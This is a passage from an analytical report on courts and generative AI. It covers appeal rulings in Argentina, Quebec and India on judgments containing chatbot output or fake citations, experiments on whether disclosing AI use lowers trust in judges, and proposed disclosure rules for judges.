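The prosecutors appealed, and the province's top court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, restored the conviction on March 13, 2026. The court held in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that a ruling may be annulled only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. An appeal court should examine the reasons a judge gives, but it has no right to know how the judge arrived at them, because deliberation is secret. Breaking the AI rules breaches a judge's duties but does not automatically invalidate the ruling.

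The top court added that public trust is preserved by making sure that judges reason for themselves and give reasons others can check, not by automatic annulments over unimportant formal defects. It sent the case to a new appeal panel to consider the lawyer's original arguments.

This rule can require evidence that the defendant has no way to get. If a chatbot decided that the camera evidence was valid, the man arguably suffered serious harm, because no judge had decided the point. But only the judge knows what he typed, and the top court held that the judge did not have to tell anyone. One of the appeal judges observed that nobody would have discovered the AI use if the judge had deleted one line.

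The trial judge's ruling may also have contained a factual error. A second appeal judge pointed out that the AI-edited part described the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", although the prosecutors had never played it at the trial. The chatbot may have added this description, or the trial judge may have written it himself. The top court's ruling does not mention the discrepancy. A false statement about the main evidence seems a better reason for annulment than the leftover sentence, which proves only that the judge used a chatbot and proofread badly.

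*Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) questions whether an AI draft is so different from a human one. Judges have long signed rulings that their clerks drafted, and nobody seriously argues that this deprives people of their right to a judge. Clerks know the case file and answer to the court, whereas a chatbot's draft may reflect neither the file nor the law. But a judge can check a chatbot's draft carefully or sign a clerk's without reading it. The paper concludes that what matters is whether others can verify that the judge checked the draft. One sign of this is that the judge can explain the reasoning when asked.

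The High Court in Andhra Pradesh asked the trial judge, whose answer settled where the fake cases had come from. The appeal judges in Esquel could also have asked the judge before they annulled the conviction. But under the top court's view of secrecy, a judge in Chubut could probably refuse to answer.

### Quebec: weigh how much the error mattered

A Canadian ruling from April 2026 falls between these two positions. It concerned a private arbitrator, whom the parties choose and pay to settle their dispute out of court. A care provider in Montreal claimed back pay from a public health institution. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the provider had given notice of the dispute too late, and he cited legal authorities to show that the contract's deadline was valid.

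According to translated excerpts published by the lawyer Barry Sookman, all five of those authorities were fake: a legal scholar's article, three court decisions and an arbitration award. Quebec's Superior Court concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his decision and failed to review the result. It annulled his award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) describes this as the first Canadian decision to deal with AI use by a decision-maker rather than by the parties.

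The court stressed that not every false reference or use of AI should have this result. Judges should weigh how serious the breach was, how far it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award. An award might stand if the AI played a minimal part or concerned a minor issue. In this case the fake authorities were the only legal support for the arbitrator's reasoning, so a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

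That last step is plausible but uncertain. A contract deadline can be valid even if every case cited for it is fake, and the arbitrator might have found real cases that supported the same conclusion. The court only had to show that the failure had probably affected the result, not that the arbitrator was wrong. This is easier to prove than the concrete harm Chubut requires, but India's rule requires no effect on the result.

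### What if the result was right anyway?

The rules differ most when an error leaves the outcome unchanged. In the earlier example, a builder sued a homeowner over an unpaid bill and lost, in a ruling that relied on an invented precedent. If several real precedents also supported the homeowner, a careful judge would have reached the same result.

| Approach | What happens to the ruling | Effect on the parties |
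|---|---|---|
| India's Supreme Court | The court annuls it | Both pay for another decision, and the builder loses again |
| Andhra Pradesh High Court | It stands, because the law was right | They pay for one appeal |
| Chubut's top court | It stands, unless the builder can show concrete harm | They pay for one appeal |
| Quebec's Superior Court | It probably stands if the ruling also cited real precedents, but may fall if the fake one was its only support | One appeal, and perhaps another decision |

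The Quebec entry depends on the type of case. A court reviewing an arbitrator's award normally can't redecide the dispute, so it can't uphold the award by finding better precedents. The Superior Court noted that an ordinary appeal might turn out differently, because an appeal court could uphold a decision that contains no legal error.

After an annulment, a homeowner who rightly won her case has to wait longer for certainty and pay her lawyer again because of the judge's mistake. None of the rulings gives the total cost, but the Esquel case allows a rough estimate. The appeal judges set the defense lawyer's fee for the appeal at a quarter of the trial fee. If a retrial cost as much as the first trial, the total would rise from 1.25 to 2.25 times the original trial fee, an increase of 80%, before any further appeal.

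The delays are easier to count:

| Case | Flawed ruling | Later decision on the AI problem | Time between them | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian loan guarantee | August 2024 | July 2026 | 22 months | Decide the bank's application again |
| Vijayawada property | August 2025 | January 2026, upheld | 5 months | Supreme Court case still open in May 2026 |
| Esquel burglary | June 2025 | March 2026 | 9 months | Hear the original appeal |
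| Quebec arbitration | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months | Choose a new arbitrator and start again |

AI caused only part of this delay. The director of Essel had other grounds for appeal and would probably have appealed anyway. In Esquel, the only delay clearly caused by the argument over AI was the five months between the annulment and its reversal, when nobody considered whether the evidence supported the conviction. Upholding a ruling does not guarantee a quick end either. In the Vijayawada case, the owners had been in court since 2019, and the Supreme Court's temporary order prevented them from using a report that the High Court had approved.

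There are still good arguments for annulling every ruling that cites a fake case. An appeal court that asks whether the result would have been the same has to guess what the first judge would have done without the fake case. It may guess wrong or be tempted to excuse a colleague. The builder also had no chance to argue against a precedent that first appeared in the ruling. And if judges know that one fake citation will get their ruling annulled, they have a strong reason to check every citation.

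The strength of these arguments depends partly on how often a new decision would change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 rulings contain fake citations and 20 of them would come out differently if a judge decided them again. The Indian rule would require 100 new decisions to correct those 20 results. If appeal courts instead looked for harm and correctly identified 18 of the 20, they would order only 18 new decisions but leave two people with the wrong result. Nobody knows the real numbers. The strict rule mostly wastes effort if fake citations nearly always appear in rulings that are sound without them, but it is much easier to defend if rulings often rely on them in place of real law.

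The strict rule could also have bad side effects. A losing party would have reason to search every citation for a flaw that had nothing to do with the loss. A dishonest party could even cite a fake case in its own brief, hoping the judge would repeat it so that the ruling would be void if that party lost. California's appeal court avoided this problem in the dog custody case by refusing relief to a man whose own lawyer had drafted the faulty order.

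Automatic annulment also discourages judges from admitting errors. If a judge finds a fake citation after issuing a ruling, and admitting it at once means certain annulment and a finding of misconduct, it becomes more attractive to stay silent and hope that nobody notices. The experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge would do better to admit the mistake before someone else proves it, but that benefit is small compared with the risk of losing a job.

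A quicker remedy is for the same judge to withdraw the ruling and issue a corrected one. Judge Neals in New Jersey did this within four weeks and reached the same result. The parties avoid a new trial and get reasons that rest on real law. But a judge who has already announced a result has an interest in defending it, and a litigant who doubts that the judge ever thought about the case may not believe the second version is any different.

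### What the judges assumed about public trust

Several of these courts justified their decisions partly by predicting what the public would think. The High Court in Andhra Pradesh warned that fictitious cases foster mistrust of the legal profession and the justice system. Quebec's Superior Court thought trust could suffer if people believed a machine had made a decision, and that the arbitrator's fake authorities were likely to shake the parties' confidence. Chubut's top court believed automatic annulments do not protect trust. India's Supreme Court relied more on the integrity of the judicial process than on public opinion.

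These claims come from experienced judges, but they are not evidence about what the public thinks. The judges in Chubut cited no survey or experiment to support their claim. Judges mostly see people who are already in court, and they have an interest in believing that the rule they prefer on legal grounds also helps the courts' reputation.

Research on related questions gives some support to both sides. In Tyler's Chicago survey, people who had been to court felt more fairly treated when there was a way to correct errors. That favors giving the builder a remedy, though an appeal that ends with a careful explanation might satisfy her as much as an annulment. But Norris and Mullinix found that giving people a count of wrongful convictions lowered their trust, and each annulment adds to the count of AI errors. A strict rule could therefore make rulings more reliable and still lower trust in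 the courts.

The effect probably also differs from person to person. An annulment may raise the builder's trust in the court and lower the homeowner's, while most of the public will see only a headline about a judge citing fake cases. A headline about a higher court letting the ruling stand could look worse, even if the result was correct.

An annulment can be right even if the courts lose some trust as a result, because the builder is entitled to have a judge decide her case for real reasons, whether or not anyone else hears about it.

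## Does disclosing that a judge used AI lower trust?

A judge who discloses using AI risks a *disclosure penalty*, a fall in trust caused by learning about the AI use, even when nobody knows of any mistake. Most experiments on courts and ordinary workplaces find this penalty, although two studies found little or none when AI only assisted a judge. Trust falls further when someone other than the judge reveals the AI use. The penalty gives judges a reason not to disclose, even though most people say they want to be told.

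### Telling, getting caught and admitting an error

In September 2023 Colin Birss, a judge on the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, publicly volunteered that he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and had put the answer in a judgment. He already knew what the answer should be and called the tool "jolly useful". *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) mentions him alongside Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who has experimented in at least two opinions with asking language models about key terms, and who also disclosed this voluntarily.

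The judge in Esquel, Argentina, didn't. He left a chatbot's sentence in a criminal judgment, and the appeal judges noticed it.

A court can admit an error without mentioning AI, as Judge Neals did when he withdrew his opinion in July 2025. People who followed the story learned about the mistake, then about the AI use, and then that officials had not explained the cause for three months. If they now trust Neals less, it's hard to know which of these is the reason.

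### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

The largest body of evidence comes mostly from outside the courts. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, investors, hiring managers and legal analysts. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

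Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports how much trust fell in three of the settings. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. On a scale from 1 to 7, a 16% drop would lower a rating of 5 to 4.2.

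Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann told people that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output. This is bad news for courts, which usually reassure the public that a judge checked everything. People who often used AI also had less trust in those who disclosed using it, and a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so requiring judges to disclose AI use would not by itself protect those who comply.

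Schilke and Reimann think the reason is that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so AI-assisted work seems less legitimate. An experiment by Rae, cited in *LLM or Human?* (2026), fits this explanation. Readers trusted a text's quality equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, but they thought writers who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. Being seen as making less effort is damaging for a judge, since effort mattered most in Tyler's Chicago survey.

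Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, which Schilke called "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". This is probably because people then learn both that the person used AI and that he or she didn't say so. But people only see this silence as hiding something if they think the person should have disclosed it. Nobody accuses a judge of hiding the use of a legal database, for example. Exposure should therefore reduce trust in a judge more in a court that requires disclosure than in one where nobody expects it.

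The trust penalty may not be universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising has had both positive and negative effects, and that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

### Experiments with judges

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Trial Courts* (Zellner, 2025), an undergraduate honors project at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, tested whether using AI lowers people's opinion of a judge. In a nationally representative sample of 519 people, those who read about a judge who used an AI sentencing tool approved of the judge significantly less than those who read about a judge who did not use AI. They also gave lower ratings on some measures of the court's legitimacy and of procedural fairness.

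Only some of the legitimacy measures fell, which fits the results on judicial scandals and those of Fine and colleagues. In their study, a judge who consulted an AI tool scored only 2% to 3% lower on legitimacy and procedural justice, but 22% lower on the balance of positive and negative words. Percentages from different scales are only roughly comparable, but the 22% drop is close to what Schilke and Reimann found for professors and designers.

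Both of these experiments involved tools that help choose a punishment or decide on bail. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) studied AI that helps write the ruling, which is closer to what has gone wrong in real courts. Participants read a ruling about the permitted uses of a public park. In one version, the court relied only on its own deliberation. In another, it used AI for legal research, and in the third, AI did both the research and the drafting, and the court merely approved the result. The text of the ruling was the same in all three versions.

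Avery measured the law's "halo," his term for whether people feel they should defer to the ruling, whether it could change their moral views, and whether they see it as a sign of what society finds acceptable. All three measures were significantly lower when AI had done both the research and the drafting. They also fell when AI had done only the research, but by less. A parallel experiment with statutes produced the same pattern.

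The text was the same in every version, so the drop in trust can't be due to worse reasoning. It's less clear that AI caused the drop. A court that "merely" approves someone else's draft sounds lazy whoever wrote it, and none of the versions had a human clerk doing the same work. Avery's 2025 abstract concludes that law influenced by AI "is not law as we know it", which is a broad conclusion to draw from these experiments. Avery is more careful in the 2026 essay, noting that the studies are few, mostly use surveys and have modest samples.

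*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports an experiment in Kenya that did include a human assistant. The 2,246 participants, chosen to match the Kenyan population by age, gender and region, each read four short cases. In one, a man rode a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule banned such taxis there to protect shoppers. The court then decided whether he had broken the rule, "guided by legal research" from either a legal researcher or a special computer program.

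Participants rated the legitimacy of the decision from 1 to 5, averaging 3.49 when the assistant was a program and 3.51 when it was a human. The researchers calculated that these data were about 25 times as likely if the type of assistant made no difference as if it did. Participants did pay attention to the details, since they gave higher ratings when the court followed the purpose of a rule (3.59) than when it followed the literal wording (3.40). They slightly preferred the human in only one of the four cases, which was about sleeping in a train station.

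The Kenyan result suggests that some of the penalty in the American experiments could be a reaction to judges using any help at all. Real judges nearly always have help, so a human clerk is the fairer comparison. But the result could have other explanations. Kenya has a backlog of about half a million cases, which may make people there more willing to accept anything that speeds up the courts, and the phrase "special computer program" may not make people think of a chatbot that invents precedents.

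Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found no clear penalty for AI assistance. Their 264 participants rated a decision as less fair when it came from an AI judge, but rated a human working with AI about the same as a human alone. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. If the three groups were equal in size, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the drop Fine and colleagues found for a judge who consulted AI.

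### A poll of Californians

In March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began piloting software that reads the filings in civil cases and drafts tentative rulings. A California court posts a tentative ruling the day before the hearing and adopts it unless a party asks to argue the case. Kolmogorov Law's *New survey finds 73% of Californians unaware courts use AI* (2026) reports a poll about this use of AI.

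| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did you know that California courts use AI to help summarize filings and draft tentative rulings? | 73% no, 27% yes |
| How would you feel if AI helped a judge do this in a lawsuit involving your business? | 64% uncomfortable, 36% comfortable |
| Should courts have to tell the parties when they used AI to prepare a ruling? | 91% yes, 4.5% no, 4.5% unsure |
| Whom would you trust to summarize a business dispute accurately? | 59% a human clerk, 11% AI, 19.5% both equally, 10.5% neither |
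| Would rulings made with AI help be less fair? | 46% less fair, 17% equally fair, 13% fairer, 24% unsure |

Kolmogorov Law, an Irvine law firm that handles business lawsuits, ran the poll itself and published the results in a press release the same day, naming no other sponsor. It surveyed 400 Californians aged 25 or over on Pollfish, an online survey platform. The firm gives a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample, and people who answer online surveys may differ from other Californians. The questions may also have influenced the answers, because people learned that courts were already using AI and considered how they would feel if it happened to them before they said whether courts should disclose it.

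Still, better sampling would be unlikely to overturn a majority of 91% to 4.5%. The figures also show that the demand for disclosure doesn't come only from people who dislike AI. Since 36% were comfortable with it and 91% wanted disclosure, at least

36 + 91 − 100 = 27%

of respondents must have been comfortable with AI and still wanted courts to disclose it. That is at least three-quarters of the comfortable group. By the same calculation, at least 55% both wanted disclosure and would have been uncomfortable with what it told them.

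Those 55% are being consistent, since people can want to know something without liking the answer. Someone buying a used car wants the seller to mention a past crash because they would offer less for the car if they knew about it.

### Why people want to know

Disclosing a judge's use of AI is useful to litigants even if it lowers their opinion of the judge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) considers a judge who asks a language model what the parties to a contract would have wanted on a point the contract does not cover. The paper compares this to ordering an expert report that neither side requested and neither can cross-examine. A litigant who learns of the query in time can object or put the same question to another model.

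*More Human or More AI?* (2026) cites research in which news readers wanted to know about AI involvement regardless of how it affected their trust.

In a small study, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice listed what the AI had done, explained that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. About two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed notice, but it was the only one that reduced their trust and their willingness to subscribe.

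Both notices, especially the detailed one, made people more likely to check an article's source. A court could see this as a benefit, though it might worry a newspaper. A lawyer who checks a ruling's citations because a notice mentions AI may catch a fake case before the deadline to appeal.

Some of the penalty may come from a misunderstanding. Altay and Gilardi linked people's skepticism about headlines with AI labels to the assumption that AI had written them entirely. A judge who writes only that a ruling was "prepared with AI" might give the same impression. Explaining the judge's own role should help, but Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that it would not remove the penalty. In the news experiment, only the longer explanation did harm.

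### What people assume when a judge says nothing

The size of the penalty depends on what people would have believed without the disclosure. In most of these experiments, the comparison group reads about someone who worked without AI or is told nothing about AI. If people already suspect that a judge used AI, staying silent does less to protect trust.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Akpinar et al., 2026) reports that when summaries of research papers had no AI disclosure, readers speculated about who or what had written them. Disclosure appears to have ended this speculation and made the summaries seem more trustworthy. Readers preferred AI-edited human writing for its clarity, and they trusted text written entirely by AI least.

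Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a judge 5.0 out of 7 if they believe the judge used no AI, 4.6 if the judge discloses it, and 4.0 if they suspect the judge of using it secretly. If a share *s* of the public is suspicious, a silent judge's average rating is

5.0 × (1 − s) + 4.0 × s = 5.0 − s.

Disclosure gives the better rating when more than 40% of people are suspicious, because 5.0 − s is then below 4.6. In the California poll, only 27% knew that courts were using AI, and not all of them would suspect it in a particular ruling. On these numbers, a judge there would still get a better rating by not disclosing. That could change as more people learn that courts use AI.

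Disclosure might also lower trust less if people came to see AI as a normal part of a judge's work. Schilke and Reimann suggest that organizations try to encourage this view. Respected judges might help by talking openly about how they use AI. Fine and colleagues found a link between trusting AI and thinking that judges trust it, but this doesn't show that judges can change anyone's mind.

### The incentive to keep quiet

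A judge who cares only about reputation would compare the certain cost of disclosing with the possible cost of getting caught. Silence is the better bet when

chance of exposure × trust lost if exposed < trust lost by disclosing.

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 10 points out of 100 and being exposed lowers it by 25, a judge who stays silent keeps more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. These numbers are also invented, but the real chance is probably far lower, since the Esquel judge was caught only because of one leftover line. If only one use in 50 came to light, exposure would have to lower trust more than 50 times as much as disclosure for disclosure to be the better choice. Schilke and Reimann's finding that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure is therefore a weaker argument for honesty than it sounds. They add that the threat of exposure encourages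 people to disclose only if someone enforces the rule strictly.

Most judges who don't disclose their AI use are probably not making this calculation. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* also describes a survey of 777 researchers, in which the likely reasons for not disclosing AI use included having decided for themselves that it was appropriate and regarding it as normal. A judge who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph may likewise see nothing to disclose. Glavina's *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?* calls European judges' and clerks' informal use of these tools, without clear guidelines or transparency, "shadow AI use".

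Whatever a judge's motive for staying silent about using AI, the silence can hurt other judges too. If the AI use comes out, people may start to wonder about others who also said nothing. So the courts as a whole have more to gain from disclosure than any one judge does.

The incentive to keep quiet is also strongest for the judges who use AI most carefully. Outsiders are most likely to discover that a judge used a chatbot by finding a fake citation, so a judge who checks every cited case before signing is unlikely to be caught. If careful judges keep quiet for this reason, the public will hear about AI in rulings mainly when it has gone wrong. People will then think it fails more often than it does, and the next judge who discloses using it will lose more trust.

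## What should courts disclose about AI use and AI errors?

Courts with written rules on AI mostly let judges decide whether to disclose that they used it. There is a good case for requiring disclosure when AI supplied law or facts that the parties had no chance to answer, and when an error has come to light. The case for labeling every AI-assisted ruling is weaker, because labels tend to lower trust in careful judges and would rarely help anyone find a mistake.

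### What judges have to disclose now

American federal judges have had interim guidance on AI since July 31, 2025, eight days after Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their faulty rulings. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Grassley that October. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate decisions to AI, should check everything it produces, and are accountable for all work done with it. They need only consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether disclosure fits with other concerns, such as confidentiality and "protecting the integrity of the Judiciary".

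A judge could follow this advice exactly and never disclose anything. Litigants can't check the wording because the judiciary refused to share a copy, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*. The guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. By then the judiciary's AI task force had prepared 30 recommendations, and more guidance was possible within a year. Formal rules are further off, as officials are moving closer to shelving a prominent rulemaking project on AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

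The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers both judges and staff. Wang (2025) lists its main requirements: users must take training, use only approved products, keep confidential information out of outside tools and review the output for bias. None of these requires them to tell the parties that they used AI. Under a rule that took effect on June 1, 2026, lawyers may also use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, but they must review the papers carefully (New York State Unified Court System, 2026).

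California came closest to making judges disclose. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy of labeling public documents that consist "entirely" of AI output. Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Generative AI Policy* (2025) has nearly the same wording. A court could presumably avoid the label by rewriting one sentence. The rule also doesn't apply to judges when they are deciding cases. Under Standard 10.80, a separate set of guidelines for that work, judges "should consider" whether to disclose AI use in content they provide to the public.

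In June 2026, State Senator Tom Umberg amended an AI bill, SB 574. The amendment would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone else who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. "We want to become transparent," Umberg told a committee on June 30, according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026).

The requirement lasted little more than a week. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, shows that lawmakers had already agreed to replace it with a requirement that the Judicial Council review Standard 10.80 every two years. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires a public review but sets no date for it.

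Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports. Californians will then have very different duties depending on their role:

| Who uses AI | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|
| A lawyer preparing a court document | Must tell the court |
| An arbitrator relying on AI-generated information from outside the record | Must tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment |
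| Court staff producing a public document entirely with AI | Must label it and name the system |
| A judge writing a ruling | Should consider whether to disclose |

Lawyers will have to disclose their AI use to judges, who won't have to disclose theirs to lawyers. The bill's ban on delegating decisions to AI applies only to arbitrators, although the R Street Institute, a think tank, reported that it covers judges. The court in Los Angeles is already testing software that drafts tentative rulings. The statewide rules don't require a judge who posts one of those drafts to label it as AI-drafted.

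Quebec's courts rely on limiting how judges use AI. Under their September 2026 guidelines, as CFJC Today describes them, judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, or to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to reason about the law, assess evidence or draft the parts of a decision that do either. Judges are responsible for every fact and citation, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used". CFJC Today's report mentions no duty to disclose the permitted uses. Judges also should not give AI tools their draft judgments, which seems to narrow the permission to revise text.

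Under the 2025 judicial guidance for England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, but they don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

European institutions have put more emphasis on telling the parties about AI use. The Council of Europe's non-binding 2018 ethical charter on AI in courts calls for people to be told of any AI processing of their case and to have a right to object. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research facts or law, or apply the law to a case. Organizations that use such systems to help make decisions about people must inform those people and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. These requirements were set to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly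 until December 2027.

However, the AI Act may not cover the riskiest behavior. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its developer intended it for, so a judge who privately consults a general-purpose chatbot might have no obligations to the parties under these provisions.

### Who can hold a judge to account?

Most of these rules assume that judges will answer for their mistakes, but litigants usually can't make them do so by suing. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had handed her entire decision to AI. He argued that a ruling no judge had made was not a judicial act, so she should lose the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions.

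In 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro ruled that a state judge could not be sued for allegedly having AI write an entire ruling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Deciding a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job, and judicial immunity covers even mistaken or malicious decisions. Navarro did not determine whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it.

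Judges have immunity for good reason, since without it many people who lose in court might sue them. But immunity also removes one way to find out what happened. If the lawsuit had gone ahead, the man could have demanded records of how the judge wrote the ruling. An appeal can correct the result without showing how the judge wrote it. ComplexDiscovery reported in August 2026 that the Fifth Circuit and an Arizona appeal court had each found defective citations or quotations, and that neither court's opinion identified AI as the cause.

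Discipline is the other option, and New York state senator Michelle Hinchey wants to make it easier. A bill she introduced in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing fabricated legal authority. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, the only body in the state that can publicly admonish or remove a judge, would decide how much the judge was to blame and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session, according to the Queens Daily Eagle.

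As described there, the bill covers nonexistent statutes and case law. An invented witness could harm a litigant more, but would apparently fall outside the definition.

### One invented precedent under five policies

In the earlier example, a builder sued a homeowner over an unpaid bill. Suppose the judge decides that the homeowner can withhold payment because the work was late, then asks a chatbot for a supporting precedent and cites the fake one it produces. The builder loses and has 30 days to appeal.

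Whether she learns about the fake case in time depends partly on what the court must disclose. The table compares five policies by how well they would help people find errors and appeal, how they would affect trust and the temptation to hide AI use or mistakes, and how well they would protect the secrecy of a judge's deliberations. The ratings are judgment calls because nobody seems to have tested the policies against each other.

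| Policy | Finding errors | Appealing | Trust | Temptation to hide | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Left to the losing side | Possible if she spots the fake in time | No penalty unless the AI use comes out | Strong once an error exists | Fully protected |
| Label on every AI-assisted ruling | Slightly better | Slightly better | Falls even for careful judges | Strong | Almost fully protected |
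| Notice when AI affects reasoning or facts | Best, if it comes before the ruling | Best | Falls in fewer cases | Moderate | Mostly protected |
| Log opened on challenge | Little help | Easier to prove harm | Little change until a challenge | Weak on court tools, strong on private ones | Most exposed |
| Public correction and register | Little help with the first error | Good, if the deadline restarts | Uncertain | Strong, unless courts reward honesty | Mostly protected |

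### No disclosure, with the judge responsible for every word

The judge signs the ruling without mentioning the chatbot. If the builder's lawyer looks up the precedent, he will find that it doesn't exist and can appeal. He doesn't need to know that a chatbot invented it, because a fake case is an error whatever its source. But if he trusts the citation, the 30 days to appeal will pass and the ruling will probably stand.

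The R Street Institute makes the best argument for not requiring courts to disclose AI use, though it is writing about lawyers. It argues that a separate disclosure rule is redundant because the duty to be accurate is the same whether or not AI helped write a document. The same reasoning applies to judges. Anyone can check a citation without knowing how the judge found it, and a judge who checks AI output properly has done nothing that needs disclosing. Not disclosing also avoids the loss of trust that disclosure can cause, and it keeps deliberation private.

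Holding judges "responsible" can mean very little in practice. The builder can't sue the judge, and a disciplinary body won't act on an error it doesn't know about. Even after opposing lawyers exposed the mistakes in New Jersey and Mississippi, neither judge officially acknowledged AI's role until a senator wrote to them. This policy works best for litigants whose lawyers check everything, although they need the least protection.

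### A label on every AI-assisted ruling

Under the clause that California dropped, the judge would have had to add a sentence such as "The court used generative AI in preparing this ruling". The builder's lawyer would then have had a reason to look up the citations. Because the same rule would apply to everyone, judges wouldn't have to decide which uses are important enough to mention. Most people also say they want this kind of disclosure.

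But the more common labels become, the less lawyers will learn from them. Suppose a court issues 10,000 rulings a year, ten of which cite a precedent that AI invented. If judges have to label any use of AI, including proofreading, they might label 8,000 of them. Someone checking only labeled rulings would have to read an average of

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800

to find each fake. If judges had to disclose only AI that supplied law or facts, they might do so in 200 rulings, and the checker would find a fake in every

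200 ÷ 10 = 20.

These numbers are invented, and they depend on judges disclosing honestly. But they show why a warning attached to nearly everything soon stops being useful.

Judges may also get the label wrong without meaning to. Some of the federal judges surveyed named an AI tool they used, then said they didn't use AI. Judge Neals didn't know his intern had used ChatGPT, so he would have left off the label in good faith. In three of the six American and Canadian rulings compared earlier, the fake case came from a lawyer's filing, so a court that had used no AI itself would have had nothing to label.

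The disclosure penalty makes this worse, because without any checks it would fall mainly on the judges who obey the rule.

### Notice when AI affected the reasoning or the facts

A narrower rule would let judges use AI for spelling or scheduling without disclosing it. They would have to tell the parties only when AI supplied a precedent, an argument or an account of the evidence that the ruling relies on.

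The best time to disclose AI use is before the ruling, as California will require of arbitrators. The judge would write to both sides, name the case the chatbot had found and give them a week to respond. The builder's lawyer would search for the case, find nothing and say so, which would keep the fake out of the ruling. The judge might even catch it before writing to them, because anyone about to send a citation to two opposing lawyers has a good reason to look it up first. If the notice appeared only in the ruling, the builder would have to appeal to fix the mistake.

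In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, five judges and a professor warn that judges who get information or advice from AI risk relying on outside influences that the parties had no opportunity to rebut (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). This risk is a reason to tell the parties about AI use even when the AI is reliable. The group adds that some local rules may require judges to disclose AI use, in keeping with the ban on private communications about a case.

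The obvious objection is that judges have always looked up cases that neither side cited. If the chatbot leads the judge to a real precedent and the judge reads it, the builder is no worse off than if the judge had found it in a law library. It would be odd to give her a week to comment only when the judge used a chatbot.

That reply is much weaker for facts. American judges may research the law on their own, but ethics rules generally forbid them to investigate the facts of a case. If a judge relies on an AI summary of the testimony, and the summary adds a witness who never appeared, the parties lose more than a chance to argue about precedents. A sensible rule could therefore require notice whenever a judge relies on an AI account of the evidence. For law, it could require notice only if the judge hasn't read the original source, though in that case the judge should probably read it.

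The appeal judges in Esquel found that it can be hard to tell when AI has affected the reasoning. For example, a judge who asks AI to shorten a paragraph may get one that omits an important qualification. Judges would also have to classify their own use of AI, and would be tempted to call it editing.

### A log that opens when someone challenges the ruling

Courts could also record AI use without announcing it. Their software would save the prompts from the judge's chambers and the tool's answers, and outsiders would see the record only if a party showed that something was wrong with the ruling.

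Brazil has some of the necessary rules. In March 2025, its judiciary adopted a binding resolution that requires AI output to be verifiable and open to challenge, as Ferrari and colleagues explain. Courts must also audit high-risk systems periodically and document them throughout their use. But auditing a system does not by itself let a litigant find out what happened in their case.

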